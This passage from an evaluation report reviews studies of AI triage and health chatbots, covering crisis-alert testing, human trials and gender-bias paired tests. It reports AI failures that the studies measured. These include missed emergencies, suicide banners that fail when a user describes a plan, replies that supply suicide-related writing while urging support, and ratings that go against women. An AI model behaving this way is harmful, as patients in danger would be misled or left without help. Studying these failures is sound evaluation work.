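The chatbot's reply to the dizzy user mixed self-care advice, emergency warnings and questions. Hua and colleagues judge that the chatbot should have asked for the missing facts and added only a brief precaution. It did ask, but only at the end, after listing 12 accompanying symptoms that would justify calling 911. The reply also told the user to call if the dizziness was "new/severe". Taken literally, that covers almost anyone whose dizziness has just started, including people who have just followed the reply's opening advice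 to sit down and sip water.

A better reply might tell the user to sit down. It might then ask about weakness on one side, slurred speech and chest pain, and say to call 911 at once if the user has any of these. If the user has none of these, skipped a meal and recovered quickly, self-care might be enough.

If the user stays at home, the reply should end with safety-netting that names a change to watch for, a time limit and an action, such as "Phone your doctor today if you feel faint again after eating". "Seek help if symptoms persist" is too vague on all three for a worried person to apply.

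Clinicians may not be the best judges of whether a reply is clear. Hua and colleagues cite a national assessment in which only 12% of US adults had proficient health literacy. In the SAFE-Triage study, clinicians and non-clinicians rated how well the same replies would work for patients, and the two groups' ratings were almost uncorrelated (0.13 for one tool and −0.12 for the other). The non-clinicians were two postgraduate students, so ordinary patients might differ from the clinicians even more.

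A tester can easily check whether a reply states one clear action by showing it to 20 people without medical training and asking what they would do first, what would change their minds and how long they would wait. If 12 would rest and eight would call an ambulance, the reply was not clear enough, even if a physician would approve every sentence in it.

### Two ways of adding rules

Operators often add rules to an LLM to make it escalate more reliably. Two studies from 2026 tested this, and the rules helped in one but did harm in the other.

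Telephone triage nurses commonly work from written guidelines, each a list of yes/no questions ordered from most to least urgent. The first "yes" determines the disposition. *ALLMTS* (Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes an LLM follow the same procedure. The LLM reads a nurse's intake note, picks one of 314 guidelines and answers its questions from the note. A fixed rule then takes the disposition from the most urgent "yes". Because the LLM never chooses the disposition, an auditor can trace each one as in an ordinary question tree.

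In one test case, a 59-year-old woman's left arm suddenly went weak, and she recovered completely within five minutes. She should still be sent to the emergency department immediately, because brief weakness of this kind can warn of a stroke. A patient or a chatbot might underestimate the urgency because she has recovered.

In SAFE-Triage, a regression model fitted to ESI levels that nurses had assigned in the past estimates the patient's level from age, sex, two long-term conditions and the main complaint. A decision tree then adjusts the estimate for symptoms recorded as yes or no. An LLM helps to extract the symptoms, rewords the questions for the patient and writes up the result.

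| | ALLMTS | SAFE-Triage |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the rules | Nurses' telephone guidelines | A statistical model of nurses' past decisions |
| Test cases | 566 notes, each written to test one guideline question | 10,030 hospital records |
| Reference standard | The guideline's disposition | The ESI level a nurse assigned in person |
| Accuracy, LLM alone | 47% | 57.5% |
| Accuracy with rules | 95% | 42.8% |
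| Under-triage, LLM alone | 10% | 13.1% |
| Under-triage with rules | 4% | 29.8% |
| Over-triage, LLM alone | 44% | 29.5% |
| Over-triage with rules | 2% | 27.4% |

The LLM alone was GPT-5.2 in both studies, so a weaker starting model does not explain the different results.

Much of ALLMTS's advantage comes from its test cases. The guidelines' publisher wrote the cases, and the developers work for a software partner of that publisher. A system that follows the guidelines should do well on questions taken from them, whereas an LLM that has never seen them has to guess the criteria for each of 14 dispositions. When the developers put the text of the chosen guideline into the LLM's prompt and let it choose the disposition directly, accuracy was 90%. Having it follow the guideline's questions one by one added five points and provided the audit trail.

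ALLMTS did far worse on cases from elsewhere. It was right in 41% of one outside set and 58% of the usable cases from the 2015 audit of symptom checkers. The second result was no better than the median checker's on the full audit set. In the first set, ALLMTS reached no disposition in more than half of the cases it got wrong. Clinical experts told Janiszewski and colleagues that the outside cases lacked detail and that a nurse would have needed to ask another question. ALLMTS works from a finished note, so it cannot ask questions.

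Both systems also treat anything the record omits as absent. If nobody wrote down whether the man's pain had spread to his arm, the system proceeds as if it had not. The notes written for ALLMTS contain the details its guidelines need, and they often list the symptoms the patient denies. Hospital notes are less complete, and each omission can make a patient look less ill. In the SAFE-Triage simulations, 78% of the answers to the rule-based tool's questions were "no", and the researchers could not tell how many of those symptoms patients had actually denied.

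The way the SAFE-Triage model calculates urgency may add to its under-triage. It estimates an average ESI level and rounds the result. Suppose a patient has a 40% chance of being level 1, a 30% chance of level 2 and a 30% chance of level 3. The average is

0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.9

which rounds to level 2, although level 1 is the most likely. A model that averages like this will seldom choose level 1, which fits the tool's heavy under-triage of level 1 patients. The model also has separate weights for only nine main complaints. That may be why it did so badly with acute neurological problems, where it under-triaged 58.3% of patients, and with injuries, where it under-triaged 48.6%.

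The SAFE-Triage data put both tools at a disadvantage. The nurses who set the reference levels had seen the patients and their vital signs, and the tools had not. The hospital had also admitted every patient in the sample, and only 43 of the 10,030 were at level 4 or 5. The study therefore shows how the tools sort very ill people, but not whether they can safely advise anyone to stay at home. But the data gave the tool with rules one advantage, because Heerschap and colleagues tested its model on the same records they had fitted it to. Its accuracy fell to 39.6% on records held back from the fitting.

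The tool's perfect repeatability is also weak evidence that it would rate real patients consistently. In the repeated runs, it calculated the ESI level from data already in the case file, not from the simulated patient's answers, so the level could not change. A real patient who described the same pain in different words on two days might still get two different levels.

Neither study shows that rules in general make escalation safer or more dangerous. A fair comparison would run the same LLM with and without the rules, on cases written by neither the rules' publisher nor the developers, and would allow "unknown" as an answer. Janiszewski and colleagues are working on a version of ALLMTS in which an unknown answer leads to another question or a referral to a nurse. Buyers should ask how any system with rules handles an unanswered question.

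### Suicide-crisis alerts

A person who describes how they intend to end their life is in more immediate danger than someone with vaguer thoughts of suicide. ChatGPT Health should display a banner for 988, the US suicide and crisis line, when the risk is high. Mount Sinai found that the banner appeared more reliably in lower-risk cases than when users described a specific plan.

OpenAI objected to the study on the grounds that patients would normally answer follow-up questions. That objection is partly valid for the asthma case but not for the banner, because a user who has described a plan has already supplied the fact that should trigger the banner. *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (Medical Economics, 2026) reports that the company also said only a limited number of people had access and that it was still improving safety before a wider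 release. The article also cites OpenAI's figure of more than a million ChatGPT users a week whose messages contain explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, so even a small failure rate would affect many people.

A paired test can detect this fault directly. The tester writes pairs of conversations that differ only in whether the user mentions a plan, runs each conversation many times, and compares how often the banner appears. It should appear at least as often when the user mentions a plan.

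Later tests of the models' replies are more encouraging. In August 2026, Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published an evaluation of 77 model versions from roughly the previous two years. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users who were suicidal, psychotic or manic. The newest models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and connected users with human support much more often than older ones did.

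But a reply can contain both help and harm. Axios' *Study* (2026), a report on the same evaluation, describes models that urged the user to seek support while also supplying the suicide-related writing the user had asked for. A tester who checked only for a helpline number would pass such replies. Transluce also found that the consumer apps were not generally safer than the versions developers use, apart from their banners about sources of help. Testers have to use the app itself to check those banners.

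*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that recognise a crisis also act on it. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' side of 718 conversations, along with a list of what a good reply to each should contain. Three LLM judges marked the replies of 25 models against those lists. Even when a model had fully recognised the crisis, it left out at least one required step towards help 35.3% of the time. The rate was 15.9% for the best model and 69.6% for the worst.

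Of the 200 incomplete conversations the researchers read, 94.5% still offered some route to a person, so 35.3% is not the share of people left without help. The 5.5% that offered none amount to about 2% of all the conversations in which a model had recognised the crisis. The more common problem was guidance that was too general, or that came too early and then disappeared. In 21% of the longer conversations in that sample, a model had mentioned a route to help in an earlier reply but not in its last one, so a user who read only the latest message would miss it.

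The replies scored about the same as the danger increased, averaging 70.0% for users who were planning to harm themselves and 71.9% for users who were already acting. ChatGPT Health's banners, by contrast, had got worse as the danger increased. One model's safety filter was badly matched to the danger. It blocked the reply in 34.2% of conversations with an escalating, agitated user but in only 0.8% of those about planning suicide. Many older safety tests would count each blocked reply as a success, because they check only whether the model refused.

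Longer replies tend to score higher on DistressBench, partly because they have more room to cover the required steps, and those steps assume American crisis services. But the central finding held up when clinicians marked a sample of 75 conversations. They found incomplete help at almost the same rate as the LLM judges (38.0% against 38.6%).

Tests should also check that a single denial of risk does not end escalation. Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps* reports that Wysa, an app with six million users, let teenagers leave its suicide-crisis pathway after denying the risk once, and did not follow up. People at risk may deny it out of fear or shame, so a test should include a user who takes back a disclosure of suicide risk and then hints at it again. Testers need not write all such users themselves, because VERA-MH, a procedure from Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026), simulates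 conversations with people who may be suicidal, evaluates the chatbot's replies and rates its safety.

### Handing the case to a person

When a system gives a patient a helpline number, the patient still has to make the call. Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks* describes an earlier study in which general-purpose chatbots gave neither a helpline number nor any other suitable referral in about a quarter of conversations with simulated teenagers.

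In May 2026 OpenAI added Trusted Contact, an optional feature that connects a user at risk of suicide with someone they trust. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) warns that setting it up may be hard for a person already in crisis. An evaluator should therefore find out how many users have switched it on, as well as whether it works for them. Alerts can also fail after a user has set them up. Chakarian's *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (2026) covers a report that found such failures in alerts meant for parents of teenagers.

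In a health service, the person taking over is usually a nurse or doctor, who needs a summary as well as an alert. Both tools in the SAFE-Triage study wrote their summaries in SBAR, a standard format covering situation, background, assessment and recommendation. For following the format, clinicians gave the prompt-only tool 5.94 out of 6 and the tool with rules 5.00. A summary can follow the format and still be wrong, and the clinicians knew which tool had written each one, which may have influenced their scores.

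Testers should look for false denials, which are symptoms the summary records as absent although the patient never said so. If a tool records every unmentioned symptom as absent, the nurse may read that a patient has no arm pain when nobody asked him, and may then not ask either. A tester can check every "no" and "denies" in 50 summaries against the conversations. The summary should list anything the system did not ask about as unknown.

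The tester must also check whether anybody reads the summary. With the operator's consent, they can send invented patients through the live system and record when the danger sign appeared, when the alert reached the staff queue, when a named person opened it and when that person contacted the patient. Some tests should run at night, at weekends and during shift changes.

Averages can hide the worst delays in opening alerts. Suppose 100 patients show danger signs, and staff open 95 of the alerts within two minutes but leave the other five for eight hours. The median wait is still at most two minutes. A report should therefore give the longest waits and the number of alerts that nobody opened before a deadline set in advance.

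The system also needs a fallback if staff miss that deadline. It can alert a second member of staff, and it should tell the patient that nobody has picked up the case and that they should call an ambulance themselves. The tester checks this by asking staff to leave one of the invented patients unanswered and watching what the system does.

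## Testing with patients and members of the public

A triage system helps patients only if they report the important facts, the system gives the right advice, and they follow it. A vignette test checks only the second step, because the tester supplies the facts and nobody has to act on the advice. Suppose people with chest pain mention the decisive symptom 70% of the time, the system then gives the right advice 95% of the time, and 70% of those who get that advice follow it. The whole process works in about 47% of cases (0.70 × 0.95 × 0.70), and a model that never made a mistake would raise this to only 49%.

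Some of these people would have gone to hospital even without advice. To find out what a system adds, a tester needs real users and a comparison group without the system.

### The Oxford trial

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), based mainly at the University of Oxford, report a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. They wrote ten scenarios about health problems that begin at home, from a common cold to a bleed around the brain. Three doctors revised each scenario until they agreed on the best of five dispositions: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, the emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know those answers, listed the conditions each scenario might involve.

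The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three LLMs (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home. Most of this control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the NHS's. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, choosing a disposition and naming the conditions behind their choice. The trial ran until each of the four groups had given 600 answers. The scenarios also described diet, habits and past illnesses, so participants using an LLM had to decide what to tell it.

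The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the LLMs:

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right disposition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| Average of the three alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using one of them | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with an LLM chose the right disposition about as often as the control group. Across all four groups, 43.0% of choices were right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Every group tended to underestimate urgency.

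The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the LLM users, so if 33% of LLM users named one, about 46% of the control group did. This may be because the NHS website has a page for each condition, which gives searchers a name to write down. For triage, naming the condition matters less than choosing the right disposition, since a person who goes to hospital in time doesn't need to know what is wrong.

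With 600 answers in each group, the margin of error on a difference between two groups is about six percentage points. The trial could have missed a small benefit from the LLMs, but not one as large as the 20-point gap between GPT-4o alone and the people who used an LLM. Even with all the facts, the models chose the wrong disposition in 44% of cases, though picking from a fixed list can itself change a model's answer. Perfect communication would therefore still have left many people with bad advice.

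### Where the information was lost

Bean and colleagues searched the conversations for relevant conditions, which shows roughly where accuracy was lost. The LLMs named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when given the full scenario, but 69% of the time, on average, in conversation with a participant. Participants named one in under 34.5% of their final answers, so at least half of those whose LLM had mentioned a relevant condition left it out.

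To see why, the researchers read 30 of the conversations. In 16, the participant's first message left out some of the necessary information. Seven of these participants added more symptoms later, and nine never did. Some asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the LLM's reply could be. One seems to have withheld facts on purpose to check the LLM's suggestions against them.

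The LLMs also made mistakes. Two began with a correct answer and added wrong ones as the participant supplied more detail. Another gave too much weight to the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the problem. One recommended the Australian emergency number to a participant in a British study.

Small differences in wording also made "very big differences", Bean told The New York Times. Two participants with the brain-bleed scenario sent GPT-4o very similar messages, and the newspaper's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) prints part of both exchanges. One participant described suddenly developing "the worst headache ever", with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, and GPT-4o told them to go to the emergency room. It told the other that they might have a migraine or tension headache and should rest in a dark, quiet room.

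Participants were also poor at choosing among the LLMs' suggestions, doing only slightly better than if they had picked at random. The LLMs mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants included an average of 1.33 in their final answers, of which 38.7% were relevant.

Anyone who repeats such a trial should record whether the decisive fact reached the system, whether the right advice appeared, and whether the user chose it. The final choice alone would not show the developer what to fix. The system needs to ask more questions if it never received the fact, but it needs to state a single action more clearly if it gave good advice that users ignored.

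### What people leave out when they write to an AI

Patients may tell a chatbot less than they would tell a doctor, according to an experiment described in the University of Würzburg's *Medical Information Provided to AI Is Often Incomplete* (2026). In the study, published in *Nature Health*, Moritz Reis, a psychologist at the university, and his colleagues asked 500 people to write reports of an unusual headache and of flu-like symptoms. They led the participants to believe that either a chatbot or a doctor would read the reports.

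Participants wrote reports that were less suitable for judging urgency when they thought they were writing to a chatbot. These reports were also shorter, averaging 228.7 characters against 255.6. The drop in suitability matters more than the drop in length, because 27 characters could be a polite greeting or a detail such as "it came on all of a sudden", which could decide whether a headache needs an ambulance. The effect also appeared among participants who had the symptoms at the time.

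The Würzburg team suggests that people expect an AI to match them to a standard pattern and to overlook what is unusual about their case. Distrust of the AI's abilities and worries about privacy may also contribute. These explanations are plausible, but the university's account doesn't describe a test of them or estimate how many wrong triage decisions the missing details would cause. Participants wrote their reports without receiving any questions, and a system that asked for the missing details might recover many of them. The team recommends asking such questions and showing users an example of a good description.

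Participants in a trial like Oxford's know that they are writing to an AI, so the results already reflect this reticence, which vignettes cannot capture.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

Developers would like a faster test that predicts the results of human trials. Bean and colleagues tried two, one of which was MedQA, a collection of questions from medical licensing exams. They selected 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios and compared each LLM's score with the results of the people who had used it. The two were largely uncorrelated. In several cases, an LLM scored over 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users gave a correct answer.

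They also replaced the participants with GPT-4o, instructed to play a patient without medical knowledge. In 300 conversations, these simulated patients did much better than the real participants, choosing the right disposition 57.3% of the time and naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time.

The simulated patients were also far too alike. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right disposition or all ten chose a wrong one. They did not predict well which scenarios people would find hard. In scenarios where simulated patients scored 10 points higher on disposition, real people scored only two or three points higher. For naming conditions, the two groups' scores were unrelated.

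The error rates in the past year's large simulations, such as the one by Transluce, may therefore not apply to real people. Simulated patients are still a good way to find faults, because a system that ignores a suicide plan has a fault whoever typed the message. Bean and colleagues simulated patients with one 2024 model and a short prompt, and better simulated patients may exist by now. A developer who relies on simulated patients should show that they reproduce the results of at least one human trial.

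### Whether newer systems do better

The Oxford trial ran from August to October 2024, and today's models have far more medical knowledge. That should improve their advice when they have all the facts, but it may help less when users leave some out. The much newer models in CARE-BENCH still often gave advice when they should have asked for more information.

The best evidence that chatbots help more when they ask questions comes from *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026). Between June 2025 and April 2026, this Google team randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users, who described their own symptoms, to five versions of a chatbot. One version let users guide the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four kept asking questions, either from a standard medical history or chosen by the model.

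The team counted an answer as accurate if one of the chatbot's top five suggestions matched a diagnosis a clinician had given the participant. All four versions that asked questions were more accurate than the user-guided one, by 27.57% on average. Versions with standard questions reached 77.5% accuracy and those with freely chosen questions 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. A developer may therefore get most of the benefit from any competent interview.

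Only 1,228 participants, or 9%, reported a clinician's diagnosis, and people who see a doctor and then answer a survey may differ from the rest. A more serious limitation for a buyer of triage software is that the results cover diagnoses, not dispositions. They also cover only the chatbot's list of possible conditions, and the Oxford participants were often shown the right condition but did not use it. SymptomAI shows how to get more facts into a system, but not that patients then made better decisions.

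Users seem to accept the extra questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), another Google study, people tried two chatbots on their own health questions. One asked a clarifying question in 87.7% of its first replies, and the other in 8.0%. Participants rated the first as more helpful and even as more efficient at getting them to an answer. Satisfaction is weak evidence of good triage, but these ratings make it hard for a developer to argue that patients would refuse to answer.

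*From Advice to Action* (Cotte, Dias Lourenço and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomised trial that comes closer to measuring people's decisions. Members of the public who used a dedicated symptom checker improved their choice of care from 53.2% correct to 64.5%, and under-triage did not rise. People who used a general-purpose LLM did not improve. Symptom checkers ask their own questions, so the interview may explain much of the difference, although the two products also differ in other ways.

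The Oxford result is therefore a reason for caution about chatbots that wait for users to volunteer the facts, but its figures don't describe the products on sale in December 2026. More trials are coming. Syfrah reproduces the registration of one, a randomised comparison of the LLM DeepSeek with an ordinary search engine, in which members of the public diagnose and triage common illnesses.

### Google's system in a Boston clinic

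People reading a scenario are not in pain and have nothing to lose if they choose badly. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's chatbot AMIE on patients who really were seeking care. AMIE interviewed adults who had booked an urgent appointment at a large primary care practice in Boston, then suggested possible diagnoses for them to discuss with their doctor. One hundred patients completed a conversation between April and November 2025, and 98 of them attended their appointment.

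A physician watched each conversation live through a shared screen. The physician had to stop it if there was an immediate risk of harm to anyone, if the AI caused the patient serious distress, if its replies could lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asked to end it. No physician had to stop a conversation. Afterwards, the physician talked to the patient and corrected any mistakes.

The physicians stepped in with remarks three times. One asked about further symptoms to rule out an emergency, which the patient turned out not to have. Another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE's error of treating a past operation as still to come. The first two remarks concerned triage and supplied the follow-up question and safety-netting that a triage system should provide itself. Three in 100 is a small proportion, but the uncertainty range is about 0.6%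 to 8.5%, and an unsupervised patient would have had nobody to make these remarks.

Eight weeks later, three physicians worked out each patient's final diagnosis from the medical record. That diagnosis was AMIE's first suggestion in 56% of cases, among its top three in 75%, and on its full list of up to seven in 90%. A list of seven may be useful to a doctor preparing for a visit, but a patient alone at home would have to choose from it, which the Oxford participants did badly.

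Blinded evaluators found no significant difference in safety between AMIE's treatment plans and those of the patients' own clinicians, but they rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and better value. The comparison is uneven because the clinicians could examine the patient and see AMIE's transcript, while AMIE had only the chat.

The study had no comparison group of patients who went to their appointment without AMIE, so it can't show whether AMIE improved anyone's care. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the work, and many of the researchers were Google employees. Physicians from the hospital supervised the conversations. Patients knew that a doctor was watching, which may have changed what they wrote. Halfway through, the team switched to a faster model because the original responded too slowly, so the results combine two versions of AMIE.

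### What zero events can rule out

The absence of safety stops is encouraging, but 98 patients are too few to rule out an uncommon problem. With a true rate of p, the chance of no stops among n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ, as with a perfect score on vignettes. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing none is the one that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

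p ≈ 3 / n

For 98 patients, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/98, or about 3%. At that rate, a service with 10,000 such conversations a week would need a physician to stop about 300 of them, though the true rate may be much lower.

The limit applies only to patients like those in the study. Clinic staff had already screened out anyone who needed emergency care. The researchers excluded pregnant patients and those whose main complaint was about mental health, and participants needed a computer and English as their primary language. None of the 98 went on to emergency care, as Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge. The study therefore can't put a limit on missed emergencies, because n would have to be the number of emergencies.

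When a supplier reports that nothing went wrong in a study, an evaluator should ask whether the sample size counts all users or only those who had an emergency. Ruling out a miss rate above 1% requires 300 emergencies with none missed. If 2% of a symptom checker's users have an emergency, the study needs 15,000 users to include that many.

### What patients did after using Ada

Cotte and colleagues followed unsupervised patients to see where they sought care, which neither the Oxford trial nor the clinic study did. They worked in Portugal, where CUF, the country's largest private health network, had built Ada's symptom checker into its app. Between November 2023 and October 2024, 1,470 adults reported, both before and after using the checker, what they planned to do. The app then offered services that they could book. The researchers checked CUF's records for visits in the next 14 days and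 emailed the people who had none.

Immediately after reading Ada's report, 33.0% of participants changed their plan, and the share who were unsure what to do fell from 12.6% to 5.0%. But plans were a poor guide to behaviour, since only 45% of the participants whose later actions are known did what they had planned to do after the assessment. A study that stops at the user's stated intention, as the Oxford trial had to, may therefore provide little evidence of where patients end up.

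These are the original plans and actual behaviour of the 717 people for whom Cotte and colleagues had both:

| | Planned before the assessment | Actually did |
|---|---|---|
| Primary care | 16.3% | 42.1% |
| Specialist | 49.7% | 29.8% |
| Emergency department | 13.4% | 21.2% |
| Home or pharmacist | 7.7% | 6.8% |
| Not sure | 13.0% | – |

The paper's discussion mentions reduced emergency visits, but its figures show that more people went to the emergency department than had planned to. That is not necessarily bad, because physicians judged 95 of the 132 emergency visits appropriate, and 54 of those 95 patients had not originally planned to go. Ada may have alerted them to the danger, or they may have got worse.

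The main result is for patients who did not go to the emergency department. Three senior CUF physicians, who did not know what Ada had advised, judged which level of care each patient had needed. Before the Ada assessment, 29.8% of the patients had planned to seek the appropriate level of care, and 64.4% of them all ended up getting it.

Ada's advice may account for only a small part of this improvement. Right after reading the report, before seeing the bookable services, 35.3% of patients had an appropriate plan, up from 30.0%. Most of the improvement came later, when the app was offering convenient appointments and the illness was taking its course. Cotte and colleagues say that they cannot separate the effect of the advice from that of the booking links. Excluding everyone who went to the emergency department also makes the result look better than it is, because it removes patients who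 planned a needless emergency visit and then made it.

Of 96 people who had planned an emergency visit, 37 chose less urgent care. Physicians could assess 29 of these cases and agreed in 27 that the patient had not needed emergency care. In the other two, a case of pneumonia and a suspected wrist fracture, Ada had recommended the emergency department but the patient went elsewhere. Both would have counted as successes for the software in a vignette test.

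The safety figures are harder to interpret. Five of the 207 people who chose less urgent care than they had planned (2.4%) later needed observation in an emergency department. Among those who went there directly, 9.8% had to return. But the people who went directly were probably sicker, so the lower figure doesn't show that choosing less urgent care was safe. Only 37 of the 207 had planned an emergency visit at all. CUF's records also miss many hospital admissions, because its private hospitals require a large deposit and patients often go to public ones instead. The 14-day follow-up is also too short to reveal a missed cancer, which only monitoring after launch could detect.

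The participants were a small and unrepresentative share of the app's users. Of 16,159 people who completed an assessment, 1,470 entered the study, and Cotte and colleagues know what 721 of them did. To take part, users had to share their report with a CUF doctor, which favoured people who already wanted to see one. People who planned to stay at home were the least likely to be included, although a wrong reassurance could harm them most.

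Ten of the paper's eleven authors worked for Ada or CUF. Public money from Germany and the European Union paid for the study. An Ada employee did the statistical analysis, and a CUF statistician audited it independently of Ada. The audit was a useful check on the arithmetic, but CUF also had an interest in its own app's success. The lack of a control group matters more than these ties, because people often change their minds about symptoms, and nobody knows how many of these patients would have made the same decision without Ada.

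### Choosing a study design

The three designs answer different questions:

| Design | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial with written scenarios (Oxford) | Whether having the system changes people's choices, including in emergencies | Whether people with real symptoms would choose the same way |
| Supervised clinic study (AMIE) | Whether real patients can use the system without frequent intervention | Whether it improves care, and what happens when nobody is watching |
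| Observational study (Ada and CUF) | Where patients go after using the system | Whether they would have gone there anyway |

A supplier needs a comparison group to show that its product reduces needless visits, so an observational study without one is not proof. No patients took part in the Oxford trial, so a critic could not use it as proof that chatbots harm patients.

The best design depends on how common the error is. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct dispositions from 43% to 50%, a trial needs about 800 people in each group, which a busy health app could recruit within weeks. Detecting a fall in missed emergencies from 10% to 5% takes about 430 emergencies in each group. In a scenario trial, researchers can give every participant an emergency, preferably from a long, varied list, so 860 people are enough. Among real users, of whom perhaps 2% have an emergency, the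 same trial would need about 43,000 people. It therefore makes sense to study emergencies mainly with scenarios, and everyday decisions with real patients.

A health service that introduces a tool in stages can get a comparison group cheaply by choosing at random which practices receive it first. For example, NHS England could draw lots among the practices that are ready for its app tool, then compare those that have it with those that don't yet, measuring how long urgent patients waited and how many later needed an ambulance.

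## Testing whether patients with equal need are treated equally

A triage system that helps urgent patients on average can still make some of them wait longer because of their sex, the way they write or a label in their records. Testers look for this with a paired test, in which they run the same case twice with one detail changed and compare the recommendations. They should change a detail that doesn't affect urgency, such as the patient's name or, if they doubt the operator's motives, the patient's insurer.

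For the 58-year-old man with the tight chest, the tester would describe him as a woman, keep the age, symptoms, pulse and medical history the same, and see whether the recommended urgency changed. Because one pair proves little, the tester would repeat this for hundreds of cases and count how often the woman got the less urgent recommendation, how often the man did, and how often they got the same one.

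A paired test needs no reference standard, because both versions of the case describe the same illness and should get the same answer, whatever that is. This makes it much cheaper to run than a test of accuracy. But when the two answers differ, the test doesn't show which was wrong.

### Telling bias from chance

Let b be the number of pairs in which the woman got the less urgent recommendation, and c the number in which the man did. McNemar's test uses only these discordant pairs, because pairs with matching recommendations say nothing about direction. If sex had no effect, each discordant pair would be as likely to go one way as the other, like the toss of a fair coin. The test statistic is

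χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

and chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only about 5% of the time. Suppose the woman did worse in seven pairs and the man in three. The statistic is 1.6, and a fair coin would split ten tosses at least that unevenly 34% of the time. With 70 pairs against 30, the ratio is the same but the statistic is 16, which is strong evidence of a difference. (For fewer than about 25 discordant pairs, it is better to calculate the coin-toss probability directly.) To see how much the difference matters, the tester divides b − c by the total number of pairs.

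LLMs can give different answers to the same text, which complicates this kind of test. Suppose a model gives a case its usual urgency level 90% of the time and a neighbouring level 10% of the time. Two runs on the same text will then disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). A tester who changed the patient's sex and ran each version once would see 18% of recommendations change, even if the model ignored sex.

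The tester should therefore start by running identical text twice and counting how often the results differ. Random changes add about equally to b and c, which leaves the difference b − c roughly unchanged but pulls the ratio b/c towards 1. An erratic system can then look fairer than it is if the tester checks only the ratio.

### What happened when testers swapped gender

In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) ran a paired test of five models on 9,346 cases built from the records of a Boston emergency department. Each case gave the patient's age, gender, main complaint, vital signs, history and medicines, along with an invented first name. They made a second version of each case by changing the gender and replacing the name with one typical of the other gender and the same race. They left out 22 cases, such as prostate complaints, where changing the gender would make no sense. Each model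 then assigned an ESI level to both versions.

They also ran the cases with the name, age and gender removed. This makes the two versions of each case identical, so differences between their results should be random.

| | Less urgent as a woman | Less urgent as a man | Total changed | Changed with name, age and gender removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 5.2% | 4.7% | 9.9% | 4.8% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 6.7% | 5.0% | 11.7% | 0.5% |
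| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8.2% | 3.8% | 12.0% | 11.9% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 6.1% | 6.6% | 12.7% | 13.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 21.0% | 22.8% | 43.8% | 63.5% |

The first two columns are calculated from the totals and female-to-male ratios that Young and Matthews report. They had decided in advance to treat any total above 5% as more than random variation, and all five models exceeded that threshold. The last column shows that 5% was too low for some models. Nemotron changed its rating more often when the two texts were identical (63.5%) than when the gender differed (43.8%), so the 43.8% is mainly evidence of instability. A model this unstable should not be used to triage patients of either sex. Mistral's changes could also all be random.

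DeepSeek shows the clearest bias. Its total barely differs between the two conditions, but when the gender was visible, its changes went against women more than twice as often as against men. Random changes would go against women and men equally often, so they can account for at most twice the smaller column, or 7.6 of the 12.0 points. That leaves a net disadvantage for women of 4.4 points, or about four cases in every hundred. Among patients with chest pain, DeepSeek rated the woman less urgent in 91 pairs and the man less urgent in 10. McNemar's statistic for that split is 81²/101, or about 65, which would occur by chance less than once in a trillion tests.

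Gemini almost never changed its rating of identical text, so most of its 11.7% comes from the name and gender. The changes went in both directions and largely cancelled out in the average. Among patients over 65, however, they disadvantaged women about twice as often as men.

In a follow-up experiment, Young and Matthews changed only the first name, to another of the same gender and race. Oddly, Gemini's rating changed in 18.5% of cases, more than when they changed both name and gender. They accessed Gemini through a different computing service in the follow-up, which may explain much of the increase. Testers should run both versions of each case on the same service, close together in time and in random order.

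Telling the model to ignore demographics left DeepSeek's ratio almost unchanged, at 2.12 instead of 2.15, and raised the total share of changed ratings to 34.3% for Mistral and 38.1% for GPT-4.1-Nano. Removing the name, age and gender is bound to eliminate the bias in a paired test, because the paired cases become identical, but it reduced DeepSeek's agreement with the hospital's own ratings from a kappa of 0.535 to 0.446. Some of that loss was predictable, since age is relevant to urgency.

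All five models are well behind the best ones available in December 2026. The written cases also lack things a triage nurse would notice, such as how hard the patient is breathing.

### When sex affects the diagnosis but not the urgency

Wong (2026), in *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, found a much larger difference in newer models, though in only one case. The patient has had a constant headache for two weeks, with blurred vision, morning nausea and spots before the eyes. These are signs of raised pressure inside the skull. Wong ran the case 30 times for each combination of age, gender and model:

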